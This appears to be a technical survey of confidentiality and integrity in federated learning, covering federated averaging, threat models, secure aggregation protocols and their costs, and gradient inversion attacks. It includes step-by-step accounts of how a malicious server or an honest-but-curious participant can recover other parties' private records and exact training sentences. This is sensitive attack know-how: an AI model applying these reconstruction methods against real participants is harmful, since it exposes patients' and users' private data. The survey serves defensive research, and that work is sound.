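# Securing model weights in federated learning: confidentiality and integrity of the aggregated model

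## How a federated model is trained and who handles its weights

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or participant, downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and sends back the resulting change. A central server combines the changes into an updated model and sends that out again, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The participants and the server exchange the model's weights, not the data itself, such as photos on a phone or medical records in a hospital. The weights are the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training and that determine its output.

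McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning and proposed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They presented it as a gain for privacy because the server never needs the raw data, but conceded that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". Much of the security research since then has aimed to reduce that trust, or the trust that participants must place in one another.

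### One training round

Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server selects participants. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current global model and a training program.
3. Each participant trains the model on its own data.
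4. The participants return their updates, and the server combines them into an aggregate, sometimes leaving out stragglers.
5. The server applies the aggregate to the global model, which it sends out at the start of the next round.

The usual way of combining is federated averaging, the rule from the 2016 paper. It counts each participant in proportion to the amount of data it holds:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

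Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the value participant $k$ returns for a weight, $n_k$ is that participant's number of training examples, and $n$ is the total across the round. Suppose three participants with 100, 300 and 600 examples return the values 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for one weight. Their shares of the examples are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new global value is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. A plain average would give about 1.17. The server repeats this calculation for every weight.

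Participants can also send the change in each weight instead of the weight itself. If the weight was 1.0 when the round began, the three updates are +1.0, 0 and −0.5. Their weighted average is −0.2, so the new global value is again 0.8. The two forms are equivalent for security, since anyone who has the old global model can convert one to the other by addition or subtraction.

Because the formula needs only totals, the server does not need to know which participant sent which update, as McMahan and colleagues pointed out. This makes it possible to train the model while hiding individual updates. The formula also depends on each participant reporting its $n_k$ truthfully. If the participant with 100 examples claims to have 9,100, its share rises from 10% to 91% and the average moves from 0.8 to 1.88.

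In the simplest version, each participant computes one gradient, a list of how the model's error would change with each weight, and takes one step, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Averaging the weights after a single step gives exactly the same model as averaging the gradients. Federated averaging lets participants take many steps before they send their weights. A participant with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 steps per round. In the 2016 experiments, this reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with taking one step per round.

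Averaging depends on the models starting from the same weights. When the Google team averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the result performed badly, but when both had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. The basic protocol therefore sends the current global model to every selected participant in every round, which is a problem for an owner who wants to keep the model secret.

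Sites in federated learning can share a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Federated Learning*, a US National Cancer Institute web page, describes a 2026 project in which four centres combine such weights, called LoRA adapters, for the medical model MedGemma. Each centre trains its adapter locally while MedGemma's own weights stay fixed. MedGemma is available for download, so the adapters are the part that needs protecting.

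### Phones and hospitals

Federations of phones (cross-device) and federations of organisations (cross-silo) run the same protocol under very different conditions. Kairouz and colleagues estimate that a phone federation draws on a million to ten billion devices and selects 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. A given phone will probably take part only once in a task, the server cannot address it individually, and 5% or more of the selected phones drop out mid-round. An organisational federation typically has 2 to 100 members, which have known identities, are almost always online, and can take part in every round.

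Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, is a current example with phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, give figures for a Japanese language model that Google trained on its older system, which computed updates on the phones. Training took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones to a round. Some 35.5 million phones were available at one time or another, and 8.5 million of them contributed, which works out at two or three contributions each. (Google's newer system does the training in protected hardware on the server side, a change that its revised definition of federated learning allows for.)

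In March 2026, four US cancer centres were testing eight projects through the Cancer AI Alliance. According to Fred Hutch (2026), one project aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiation. Researchers at Fred Hutch, the Seattle member, first choose a model design using their own records. Each participating centre then trains the model on about 70% of its de-identified data and sends the weights to a central location, which merges them and sends the result back. The centres test the merged model on the remaining 30% of their data.

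In the Gboard example, each phone supplied roughly 1/6,500 of a round. With four hospitals, each supplies a quarter on average, so a bad update does far more damage and an honest one is much easier to pick out of the total. But hospitals are identifiable, have contracts and lawyers, and can run heavier cryptography than phones can.

Institutions accept these complications because the shared model can be much better than anything they could train alone. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that included J.P. Morgan, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada, simulated five banks that each saw different kinds of payment fraud. The researchers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both catching fraud and avoiding false alarms. Models the banks trained alone averaged 0.643. Federated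 averaging reached 0.903, close to the 0.925 from pooling all the data. The transactions were synthetic, and the researchers assumed that every bank behaved honestly.

### Who sees what

In the plain protocol, before anyone adds a defence, five kinds of party come into contact with the weights.

| Party | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Its own data and update, and the global model in every round it joins | Its own data, update and reported number of examples |
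| Server | Every update and its sender, and every version of the global model | Who takes part, which weights each participant receives, and the aggregate |
| Network intermediary, such as an internet provider | The full content of unencrypted messages; the size, timing and endpoints of encrypted ones | Any message that lacks a check against tampering |
| Model's owner | The finished model, and often intermediate versions and several training runs | The training program and its settings |
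| Final user | The model's answers, and its weights too if the model runs on the user's own device | Nothing during training |

The company that owns the model often runs the server too, as with Gboard. In a hospital alliance, the members might own the model while a cloud provider runs the server. The server itself can involve several parties. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the data scientist who writes the analysis, the operator who runs the platform, and the data centre that owns the machines. The data centre may have no interest in the model, but it controls the hardware and usually the software layer beneath the server program.

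The risk in the row for participants is easy to underestimate. In a phone federation, anyone who takes full control of one selected phone gets a copy of that round's global model. *Decentralized Deep Learning for Multi-Access Edge Computing* (2021) describes participants' equal access to the model as a huge attack surface.

### What encryption in transit already covers

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects against most of what a network intermediary could do. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on fresh keys. They then encrypt every message and attach a check value that exposes tampering. If the participants also have certificates, the server can verify which hospital it is talking to.

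A digital signature adds evidence that remains after the connection closes. If a hospital signs its update together with the round number, anyone with the hospital's public key can later confirm that the hospital sent exactly these weights for that round and that nobody substituted an old update.

None of this prevents abuse by the server or the hospitals. The server decrypts what it receives, so it can read every update. A hospital that trained on falsified records can still put a valid signature on the result. The server's signature on a global model proves that the model came from the server, but not that the updates were averaged correctly. Unless the hospitals compare the models they receive, the server can also sign two different models and send them to different hospitals without being detected.

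Certificates also need an issuer, and if the server's operator issues them, it can create fake participants and certify those too. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists mutual identity checks between participants and servers, ideally through an independent certificate system, among its goals for 2025 and after. This goal is modest by the standards of web security, but hard to meet with hundreds of millions of phones that are supposed to stay anonymous.

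### Semi-honest, malicious and colluding parties

A semi-honest party, which many papers call "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from what it sees. Daly, Eichner and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot deploy new code on the server but can store and analyse everything that arrives there. An employee with access to the logs would be one example.

A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. A malicious participant can send any numbers as its update. A malicious server can send different weights to different participants and learn about their data from how the updates differ, an attack that *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) includes in its threat model. The server can also group one real phone with simulated phones that all contribute zero, so that the sum equals the real phone's update. Eichner and colleagues treat such Sybil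 attacks, which use fake identities, as a serious weakness of cryptographic schemes that hide single updates inside a sum.

Collusion means that two or more parties pool what they know or coordinate their deviations. In the worked example, the server can work out what one participant sent if the other two collude with it. Suppose the server learns only the totals, which are 1,000 examples and a weighted sum of 800. The participants with 100 and 300 examples tell the server that they contributed 200 and 300 to that sum. That leaves 300 from the other 600 examples, and dividing the two gives 0.5, the value the third participant sent.

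The two of them received the new global value of 0.8, so they can do the same subtraction without the server's help if they know the total number of examples. Encryption does not prevent this, because the calculation uses a result that every participant is meant to have. With thousands of phones in a round, the attacker would need nearly all of them to do this.

A security claim has to specify the attacker. Kairouz and colleagues give the example of a guarantee against someone who can observe everything on the server but not alter it, and who fully controls up to a certain fraction of the participants. The same system may still offer weaker protection against a stronger attacker.

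### Four tools

Most defences build on one or more of these:

- Secret sharing splits a value into several shares. A set number of shares rebuilds the value, and fewer reveal nothing about it.
- Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add encrypted numbers, and in some schemes to multiply them, without decrypting them. Only someone with the secret key can read the result.
- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Through attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which code is running inside, and a participant can check that statement before sending anything.
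- Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's or one participant's data can change what a system releases. For a randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in that data, it requires $P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$ for every set of outcomes $S$, so smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection.

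### What "securing the weights" can mean

Take three hospitals that train a model to read chest X-rays, with a cloud company running the server. They might want any of the following:

- Secrecy of each update: neither the cloud company nor another hospital can learn what one hospital sent.
- Limited leakage from the combined model: people who hold or query the model can learn little about any patient or any one hospital's data.
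- Secrecy of the model from the server: the cloud company combines weights that it cannot read.
- Secrecy of the model from the participants: the hospitals help to train a model that they cannot copy.
- Correct aggregation: the hospitals receive the right combination of the updates they submitted.
- Resistance to malicious updates: a minority of hospitals cannot ruin the model or steer it.

Any of these can hold while another fails. Suppose the hospitals use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the cloud company's server see the aggregate of their updates but no single update. The finished model may still have memorised a patient's scan. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that trained models can leak whole images and snippets of text.

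Conversely, if the company receives the updates in the clear and adds enough noise before it releases the model, the release can satisfy differential privacy even though the company's own staff can read every update. NIST calls the two goals input privacy and output privacy. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) makes the same distinction, assigning cryptography to the inputs and differential privacy to the outputs.

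If the hospitals encrypt their weights under a key that only they hold, the cloud company can add up the encrypted weights without seeing the model. But any hospital employee who can use the key can copy the model and sell it. A software firm that owned the model might prefer to run the training inside TEEs at the hospitals. The hospitals then could not copy the weights, but the operator of a server that received them unencrypted still could.

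Integrity also requires two separate protections, one against bad updates from hospitals and one against a dishonest cloud company. The company can prove that it averaged the three updates correctly, but the proof will be sound even if one hospital trained on scans with swapped labels. A combining rule that limits the effect of one bad hospital doesn't prevent the company from handing out a different model.

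Specialists also confuse these goals. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed honest banks, and they suggest adding secure aggregation to address this. But secure aggregation, in the usual sense of the term, would make a dishonest bank harder to catch, because it would hide each bank's update from the server.

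## Keeping each participant's update secret from the server

Update secrecy means that the server learns nothing about a single update except what follows from the aggregate. Under the usual definition, a server that colludes with some participants may learn the sum of the other participants' updates, but nothing more about any one of them. As the earlier subtraction example showed, this guarantee is useful only in rounds with several honest participants.

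### What a single update reveals

An update can expose a participant's data, and in the simplest case an observer can recover that data with one division. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that an observer can sometimes tell from a phone's latest update which words its owner typed.

Consider a linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W$ and adds biases $b$, giving $y = Wx + b$. If $L$ is the training error on one example, the chain rule gives

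$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}$$

The unknown factor is the same in both, so it cancels:

$$x_j = \frac{\partial L / \partial W_{ij}}{\partial L / \partial b_i}$$

This works for any output $i$ whose bias gradient is not zero. Suppose a patient's record enters the layer as (3, 5) and the error changes by 0.2 per unit of the first output. The gradient then contains 0.6 and 1.0 for the two weights and 0.2 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by 0.2 recovers the record, 3 and 5. If the hospital instead sends the change in its weights after one training step, the learning rate multiplies all three numbers and cancels in the division.

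A second record in the same batch blurs the result. If it is (1, 9) with a factor of 0.3, the sums are 0.9, 3.7 and 0.5, and the division gives (1.8, 7.4), which is a mixture of the two patients. For batches and deeper networks, attackers therefore usually work by trial and error. They start with random dummy data, compute the gradient it would produce, and keep adjusting it to bring that gradient closer to the observed one. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) writes this as a minimisation over candidate batches $B$, where $B^*$ is the private batch, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ a measure of distance:

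$$\arg\min_{B}\ \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_\theta L(B),\ \nabla_\theta L(B^*)\big)$$

Images suit this method better than text because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker, while there is nothing halfway between two words. To recover text, the attacker has to round each result to a token, a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Early attacks on text recovered only short passages from small batches, with errors.

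### Exact recovery of text

Petrov and colleagues avoided the rounding problem in *DAGER* (2024) by testing tokens instead of adjusting them. The attack targets transformers, the networks behind current language models, which represent each token as a vector of $d$ numbers called an embedding. The number $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. For a batch of $b$ tokens, stack the embeddings as the rows of a matrix $Z$. One of the attention layer's weight matrices, $W_Q$, turns them into $Q = ZW_Q$, and its gradient is

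$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the private embeddings. If $b$ is smaller than $d$, the columns normally span a $b$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional space, and all the private embeddings lie in that subspace. With two tokens in three dimensions, for example, the subspace would be a plane. A random vector almost never lies in the subspace.

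The server knows the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, so it can measure each one's distance from the slice and keep those for which it is practically zero. It then repeats the test on the second layer, where an embedding also depends on the preceding tokens. If the model processes text from left to right, the server can extend a sentence one token at a time and discard each extension that fails the test.

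*DAGER* reports near-perfect recovery of batches of up to 128 sequences, with ROUGE scores above 0.99. ROUGE measures overlap in words and word pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack also worked on federated averaging with several local steps and on LoRA adapters.

The test stops working when the number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension $d$, because the slice then fills the whole space and every token passes. If $d$ = 4,096, a batch of 128 sentences with 30 tokens each is under the limit, at 3,840 tokens. With 40 tokens per sentence, the total is 5,120 and the test fails. Larger models usually have a larger $d$, so they expose more text. Other inversion methods can work beyond this limit. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered exact sentences from aggregates of up to $4d$ tokens.

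Other recent work addresses complications of real training. Many training programs use dropout (unrelated to participants dropping out), which switches off random parts of the network at each step and distorts the gradient in a way hidden from the attacker. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) presents an attack called GRAB that estimates which parts were off while it reconstructs the text.

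Noise is a bigger problem for DAGER because it makes even the correct tokens miss the slice. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pass-or-fail test with a gradual search that moves candidate embeddings towards the slice. In tests that added noise of the kind used for differential privacy to the gradients of left-to-right models, DAGER recovered almost nothing, while TIGER kept a word-overlap score above 70% for noise levels up to $\sigma = 10^{-3}$. On models that read the whole text at once, which had been harder to attack, TIGER scored 60% on batches of up to 16 sequences. Adding a little noise or lowering numerical precision is therefore a poor substitute for hiding the update.

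### Masks that cancel in the sum

In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each participant masks its update with random numbers before sending it. Each pair of participants shares a mask, which one adds and the other subtracts, so the sum of the updates is unaffected.

For example, three participants could hold the values 5, 7 and 9 and calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Participants 1 and 2 share the mask 30, participants 1 and 3 share 12, and participants 2 and 3 share 41.

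| Participant | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +30 +12 | 47 |
| 2 | 7 | −30 +41 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | −12 −41 | 56 |

Participant 3's result is −44, which becomes 56 after adding 100. The server adds 47, 18 and 56 to get 121, and keeps the last two digits, 21, which is the correct sum of 5, 7 and 9. It cannot determine whether the values were 5, 7 and 9 or, say, 20, 1 and 0, because for any three values that sum to 21, some set of masks produces exactly these messages, and every set of masks is equally likely.

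Because the arithmetic wraps around at 100, a random mask makes the message equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. Without the wrap-around, an unusually large message would suggest a large value.

Participants do this for every weight, after converting the update to whole numbers. The modulus must exceed the largest possible sum, or the sum itself could wrap around. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) used numbers of up to $2^{22}$ and a modulus of $2^{32}$ for at most 70 simulated hospitals. The largest possible sum was about 294 million, well below the modulus of about 4.3 billion.

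Each pair must also agree on a mask that the server doesn't know, even though phones can usually reach each other only through the server. Diffie–Hellman key agreement makes this possible. One participant picks a secret number $a$ and publishes $g^a$, calculated in a suitable mathematical group. The other picks a secret number $b$ and publishes $g^b$. Both can then compute $g^{ab}$, but nobody knows a practical way to compute it from the two published values alone.

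The pair uses the result as a seed for a pseudorandom generator, which stretches it into a mask as long as the model, so the phones exchange 256-bit keys instead of masks with millions of entries.

### When a participant drops out

Suppose participant 3's phone loses its connection before sending 56. The server has 47 and 18, which add up to 65, but the actual updates, 5 and 7, add up to 12. The extra 53 is the sum of the masks 12 and 41, which participant 3's number would have cancelled.

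The server could ask participants 1 and 2 for those masks, but one of them might drop out while answering, and the server would have to start another recovery. To avoid this, each participant secret-shares its private key among the others in advance. Any large enough group of remaining participants can then supply the shares needed to rebuild participant 3's key. The server uses that key to regenerate 12 and 41, subtracts them and gets 12.

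But participant 3 may only have been slow. If its 56 arrives after the server has rebuilt the key, the server can add back 12 and 41, get 109, and read off the private value, 9. A malicious server could do this on purpose by pretending the message never came.

Each participant therefore adds a self-mask that it shares with nobody. If the self-masks are 20, 35 and 64, the messages become 67, 53 and 20. If participant 3 drops out, the server adds the messages 67 and 53, subtracts the self-masks 20 and 35 and the leftover pairwise masks, which total 53, and gets 12 as before. If participant 3's message then arrives late, the server can remove its pairwise masks but gets 73, which is the update 9 plus the self-mask 64 that the server doesn't know.

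The server needs the survivors' self-masks, so the participants secret-share the seeds of these as well. For each participant, the others will release shares of either the private key or the self-mask seed, never both. The whole protocol runs as follows:

1. Each participant sends the server two public keys, one for making masks and one for encrypting messages to other participants. The server passes them on.
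2. Each participant splits its private masking key and its self-mask seed into shares, encrypts them for the others, and sends them through the server.
3. Each participant sends its masked update.
4. If the server might be malicious, the remaining participants sign the list of those whose updates arrived, and check one another's signatures.
5. They send the server shares of the self-mask seeds of everyone on that list and of the private keys of those who dropped out. The server removes the masks.

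Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit entries, each participant transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from the larger modulus, because the sum of 1,024 such entries needs 26 bits.

Dropouts greatly increase the server's computing time. In a single-threaded Java prototype with 1,000 participants and 100,000 entries, the server needed 4.9 seconds when nobody dropped out, three minutes when 10% did, and almost seven minutes when 30% did. For each missing participant, it had to regenerate a separate mask for every participant who remained. These tests left out the signatures in step 4, which add slight overhead.

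### Cheaper protocols

*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduces the work by having each participant exchange masks and shares only with a small set of neighbours in a random network. If each of 1,000 participants has, say, 30 neighbours, the server regenerates at most 30 masks per dropout instead of up to 999. The number of neighbours each participant needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants.

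The network must stay connected. If it splits into separate clusters, the masks cancel within each cluster, and the server learns several smaller sums. Bonawitz and colleagues had already warned that a malicious server might choose whom to declare missing to cause such a split.

*LightSecAgg* (So et al., 2021) removes pairwise masks. In the example, the participants would use only their self-masks and send 25, 42 and 73. They would also distribute pieces of those masks, encoded so that adding pieces of different masks gives a valid piece of their sum. If participant 3 drops out, the others add their pieces for participants 1 and 2, and the server learns only that the two masks total 55. It subtracts this from 67, the sum of 25 and 42, to get 12, the sum of the two updates. The server reconstructs only one summed mask, however many participants drop out.

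In tests with up to 200 participants and four types of model, LightSecAgg made training 8.5 to 12.7 times faster than the 2017 protocol and 2.9 to 4.4 times faster than the neighbour version. However, it assumes that everyone is semi-honest, and participants have to send each other pieces of whole masks, whereas the older protocols need only shares of short seeds.

All three protocols also make participants wait for one another. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write that having to keep phones online for several rounds limited the use of Google's earlier secure aggregation systems. If ten suitable phones check in per second, collecting 10,000 takes about 17 minutes, and the first may have gone offline by the time the last checks in.

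*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), also from Google, requires only one message from each ordinary participant, who can send it at any time. The participant encrypts its update with a short random key, then encrypts that key with a committee's public key. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee decrypts only the sum of the keys, which unlocks only the sum of the updates. A committee member's work does not depend on the length of the update, but more than half of the members must be honest.

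An attacker who can see what the server receives could try to exploit the addition to expose one participant's key. Suppose participants 1 and 2 have the keys 4 and 6. The attacker can submit the negative of their encrypted sum without reading either key. When participant 3 adds its key, 8, the total is 4 + 6 − 10 + 8 = 8, so the committee unknowingly decrypts participant 3's key. To prevent this, each participant must attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the participant knows the key it encrypted without revealing the key.

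The proof requires the most computation, taking a participant up to 1.8 seconds to make and the server up to 407 milliseconds to check. Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that Flamingo, a 2023 protocol with a committee and a single setup phase, needs about 2.5 milliseconds of server time per participant. Even so, they put the computing bill for a million participants at under 50 cents.

The upload was 494 KB for 100,000 entries and 38 MB for ten million. (Elsewhere in the paper they give about 10 MB for ten million 16-bit entries, which is less than the 20 MB that the unencrypted numbers would occupy.)

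If the server may be malicious, Willow also needs helpers called verifiers to check that the server counted each contribution no more than once. Their total work grows in proportion to the number of participants. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) compressed the evidence for 8 million participants to under 60 KB, which a verifier can check in less than a second. They also found a gap in Willow's security proof. The zero-knowledge proofs must remain sound even when an attacker has seen other participants' proofs and tries to adapt them.

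Google now uses a one-message protocol of this kind inside TEEs, though for statistics rather than model training. Gascón and Raykova describe using it to measure how well Android's SafetyCore service detects unwanted content.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Aion*, cut the repeated setup instead. Each participant secret-shares one seed with a group of aggregators at the start of training. In round $r$, it derives a new mask from its seed $m$ with a function that preserves addition, apart from small errors that the protocol corrects:

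$$F(m_1, r) + F(m_2, r) = F(m_1 + m_2, r)$$

The aggregators add their shares and reconstruct only the combined mask. Reusing the seeds can expose them. If the seeds are 20, 35 and 64, and the aggregators reveal a total of 119 for all three participants and 55 for the first two, subtraction gives the third seed. Liu and colleagues address this either by having participants select themselves secretly at random or by revealing only the combined mask for the round, not the total of the seeds.

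In a test with 4,096 participants and 8 aggregators, Aion achieved a 564-fold speed-up over Flamingo and used 98% less communication. The speed-ups in these papers are hard to compare because their baselines and trust assumptions differ. For example, LightSecAgg's figures cover total training time, and Aion needs several aggregators that do not all collude.

| Protocol | Messages from a participant per round | What the server or aggregators reconstruct | Extra helpers |
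|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | Four, or five against a malicious server | A mask for each survivor, and one for each pair of a dropout and a survivor | None |
| Bell and colleagues | Several, with shares only for neighbours | As above, but only for pairs of neighbours | None |
| So and colleagues | Three | One combined mask | None |
| Bell-Clark and colleagues | One | One combined key | A committee, and verifiers if the server may be malicious |
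| Liu and colleagues | One, after a single setup | One combined mask | Several aggregators |

Counting only ordinary participants' messages leaves out the committee's work. According to *DisAgg* (2026), Willow's committee goes through two rounds of setup and two of decryption. In *OPA* (2024), Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou designed a protocol in which committee members, like ordinary participants, communicate only once per aggregation and need no setup.

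### A malicious server

A malicious server can try to expose a participant's update by lying about who dropped out. It tells some participants that participant 3 is missing and collects shares of participant 3's private key from them. It tells the rest that participant 3 is still there and collects shares of participant 3's self-mask seed. With enough shares of both, it can remove all the masks from participant 3's update.

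The signatures in step 4 of the 2017 protocol prevent this. Participants release their shares only when at least $t$ of them have signed the same list. An honest participant signs only one list, but a participant colluding with the server might sign two. With $n$ participants and $c$ colluders, the server can collect at most $(n - c) + 2c = n + c$ signatures. Two conflicting lists need $2t$ signatures, so the attack fails if $2t > n + c$.

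With 1,000 participants, a threshold of 667 protects against a server that colludes with up to 333 of them. Any sum the server obtains then includes updates from at least 334 honest participants. However, the round fails if more than 333 participants drop out.

**Different models for different participants.** The server can also isolate one participant's update without tampering with the masks, by sending participants different models. *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack, which Pasquini and colleagues discovered. The server might send participants 1 and 2 a model whose weights keep a layer's neurons permanently off, so that their gradients for that layer are zero, and send participant 3 a working model. The masks still cancel, and the sum is 0 + 0 + 9, which is participant 3's update for that layer. Stronger encryption of the updates would not help, because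 the server obtains this update from a legitimate sum.

Participants can counter this attack by checking that they all received the same model. In Sultan and colleagues' protocol, intermediate servers collect authentication codes computed from the model each participant received, and a mismatch exposes the attack. This works if at least one intermediate server and two participants are honest. In Aion, the aggregators agree on the model by a vote designed to tolerate some malicious voters. Members of a small hospital alliance could simply compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the model, over a channel that the server doesn't control.

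Comparing hashes does not help if the server sends every participant the same manipulated model. The server might choose weights so that one neuron responds to only one example in a batch. The other examples then contribute nothing to that neuron's gradients, so dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers the one example exactly, as in the single-record case. If only one example in the whole round activates the neuron, the same division also works on the sum of the participants' updates.

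Such attacks can be effective even on large batches, according to Kalikman and colleagues, but participants may detect them if they can audit the model or the protocol. A hospital can test whether the model it receives performs sensibly on its own patients, or have an expert look for layers with suspicious weights. An ordinary phone user depends on someone else to make these checks. A well-disguised malicious model might also pass as normal in the early rounds, when the weights are still close to random.

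If the server invents fake participants 1 and 2, it knows the masks 12 and 41 because it helped create them. Participant 3 also gives it shares of the self-mask seed. The server can then remove every mask, while the round looks normal to participant 3.

Bonawitz and colleagues assume either a public key registry, in which participants can register keys only for themselves and can verify one another's signatures, or a server that at least passes on the public keys honestly. The neighbour-graph protocols need one of these assumptions too. Gilbert (2022) argues in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* that valid keys do not make their owners trustworthy, and that a malicious server might bribe, compromise or impersonate the organisation that runs the registry.

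Hospitals can largely solve this problem because they know who the other members are. In Rajabi and Toorani's system, the server must commit to the complete list of public keys with a Merkle tree, which reduces the list to one short hash. Each hospital can check that a key belongs to the committed list. Signed messages and acknowledgments make it harder for the server to give hospitals conflicting accounts of who is taking part. These checks increased computation, communication and the length of each round in simulations with 10 to 70 hospitals.

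Phones are more difficult. Willow is easier to deploy because it needs no key registry for ordinary participants, but its verifiers cannot tell whether a contribution came from a real person. They check only that the server counted each contribution at most once, so the server could still combine one real phone's contribution with those of simulated phones.

Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest differential privacy as a mitigation. Gilbert likewise proposes that participants add noise before sending their updates, which gives some protection even if every other participant in the round is fake. In Gilbert's tests, known reconstruction attacks failed against noisy updates. But those tests predate DAGER and TIGER, so they don't show how much noise would stop these newer attacks.

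### What the server still learns, and what it can no longer check

Even if the protocol works perfectly, the server still receives the sum of the updates. In Bonawitz and colleagues' keyboard example, the server may learn that somebody in the round typed a certain word, but not who. If the word is an unusual surname or a password, the sum alone may be enough to do harm.

Masking also prevents the server from looking for bad updates. If participant 3 in the running example doubled its value from 9 to 18, the server would get a sum of 30 instead of 21, and it could not tell whether someone had cheated or the three values were just larger. Without masking, it could compare the 18 with that participant's earlier updates or with the other two values.

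Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol does not check whether inputs are within range. With the methods they considered in 2017, even one proof that an input was within range would have required more resources than the entire protocol, although later researchers have made proofs about hidden updates much more efficient. A malicious participant can also make others abort by sending malformed shares, which leaves the server with no sum. The 2017 protocol has no efficient way to identify the culprit, who can try again in the next round.

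## What the aggregated model reveals about the training data

Secure aggregation does not keep the global model's weights secret from the other participants, who receive every new version in readable form. It also does not limit what they can learn from those weights about the training data.

### Recovering sentences from successive models

In November 2026, Shrikanth and colleagues showed that an ordinary participant can recover other participants' training sentences word for word. The attacker is semi-honest and uses only its own gradient and the global models that everyone receives.

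Suppose $c$ participants each compute a gradient $G^{(j)}$ on their private text. The server averages these gradients to get $G$, multiplies the result by a learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts it from the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta G$$

The attacker holds both models, so it can compute $G = (\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_{\text{new}})/\eta$. It then removes its own gradient $G^{(a)}$, which leaves the average gradient of everyone else:

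$$R = \frac{c\,G - G^{(a)}}{c-1}$$

For example, with four participants and a learning rate of 0.1, one weight might fall from 1.00 to 0.94. The average gradient was therefore 0.6 and the total 2.4. An attacker whose own gradient was 0.9 can subtract it to find that the other three add up to 1.5, an average of 0.5. Secure aggregation does not prevent this because its masks cancel when the updates are summed.

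$R$ still mixes the sentences of all the other participants, often with too many tokens for DAGER's subspace test. Shrikanth and colleagues separate the sentences in four steps.

A language model has an input table with one row of weights for each token it can read. If the model uses a separate table to predict tokens, a token that doesn't appear in anyone's text gets a zero gradient in the input table. The attacker can therefore identify tokens in the private text by listing the rows with nonzero gradients. In one test, this recovered 866 of the 921 tokens in the private text and no wrong ones.

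The attacker also needs clues about context, and here the attack depends on the model's design. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In a parallel-residual model, both parts read the same input side by side. The first feed-forward part therefore sees only the token itself, and the attacker can calculate its internal activation $a_{\text{tok}}$ for every token on the list. The gradient of that part's output weights is

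$$G_{\text{mlp}} = \sum_{\text{tok}} d_{\text{tok}}\, a_{\text{tok}}^{\top}$$

where $d_{\text{tok}}$ adds up the error signals from all the places where the token occurred. These signals depend on the words that followed. The attacker knows everything in the equation except the $d_{\text{tok}}$, and solves for them by least squares. A unique solution requires no more distinct tokens than the feed-forward part is wide. DAGER's limit is stricter because it counts repeated tokens too, and compares the total with the smaller hidden dimension.

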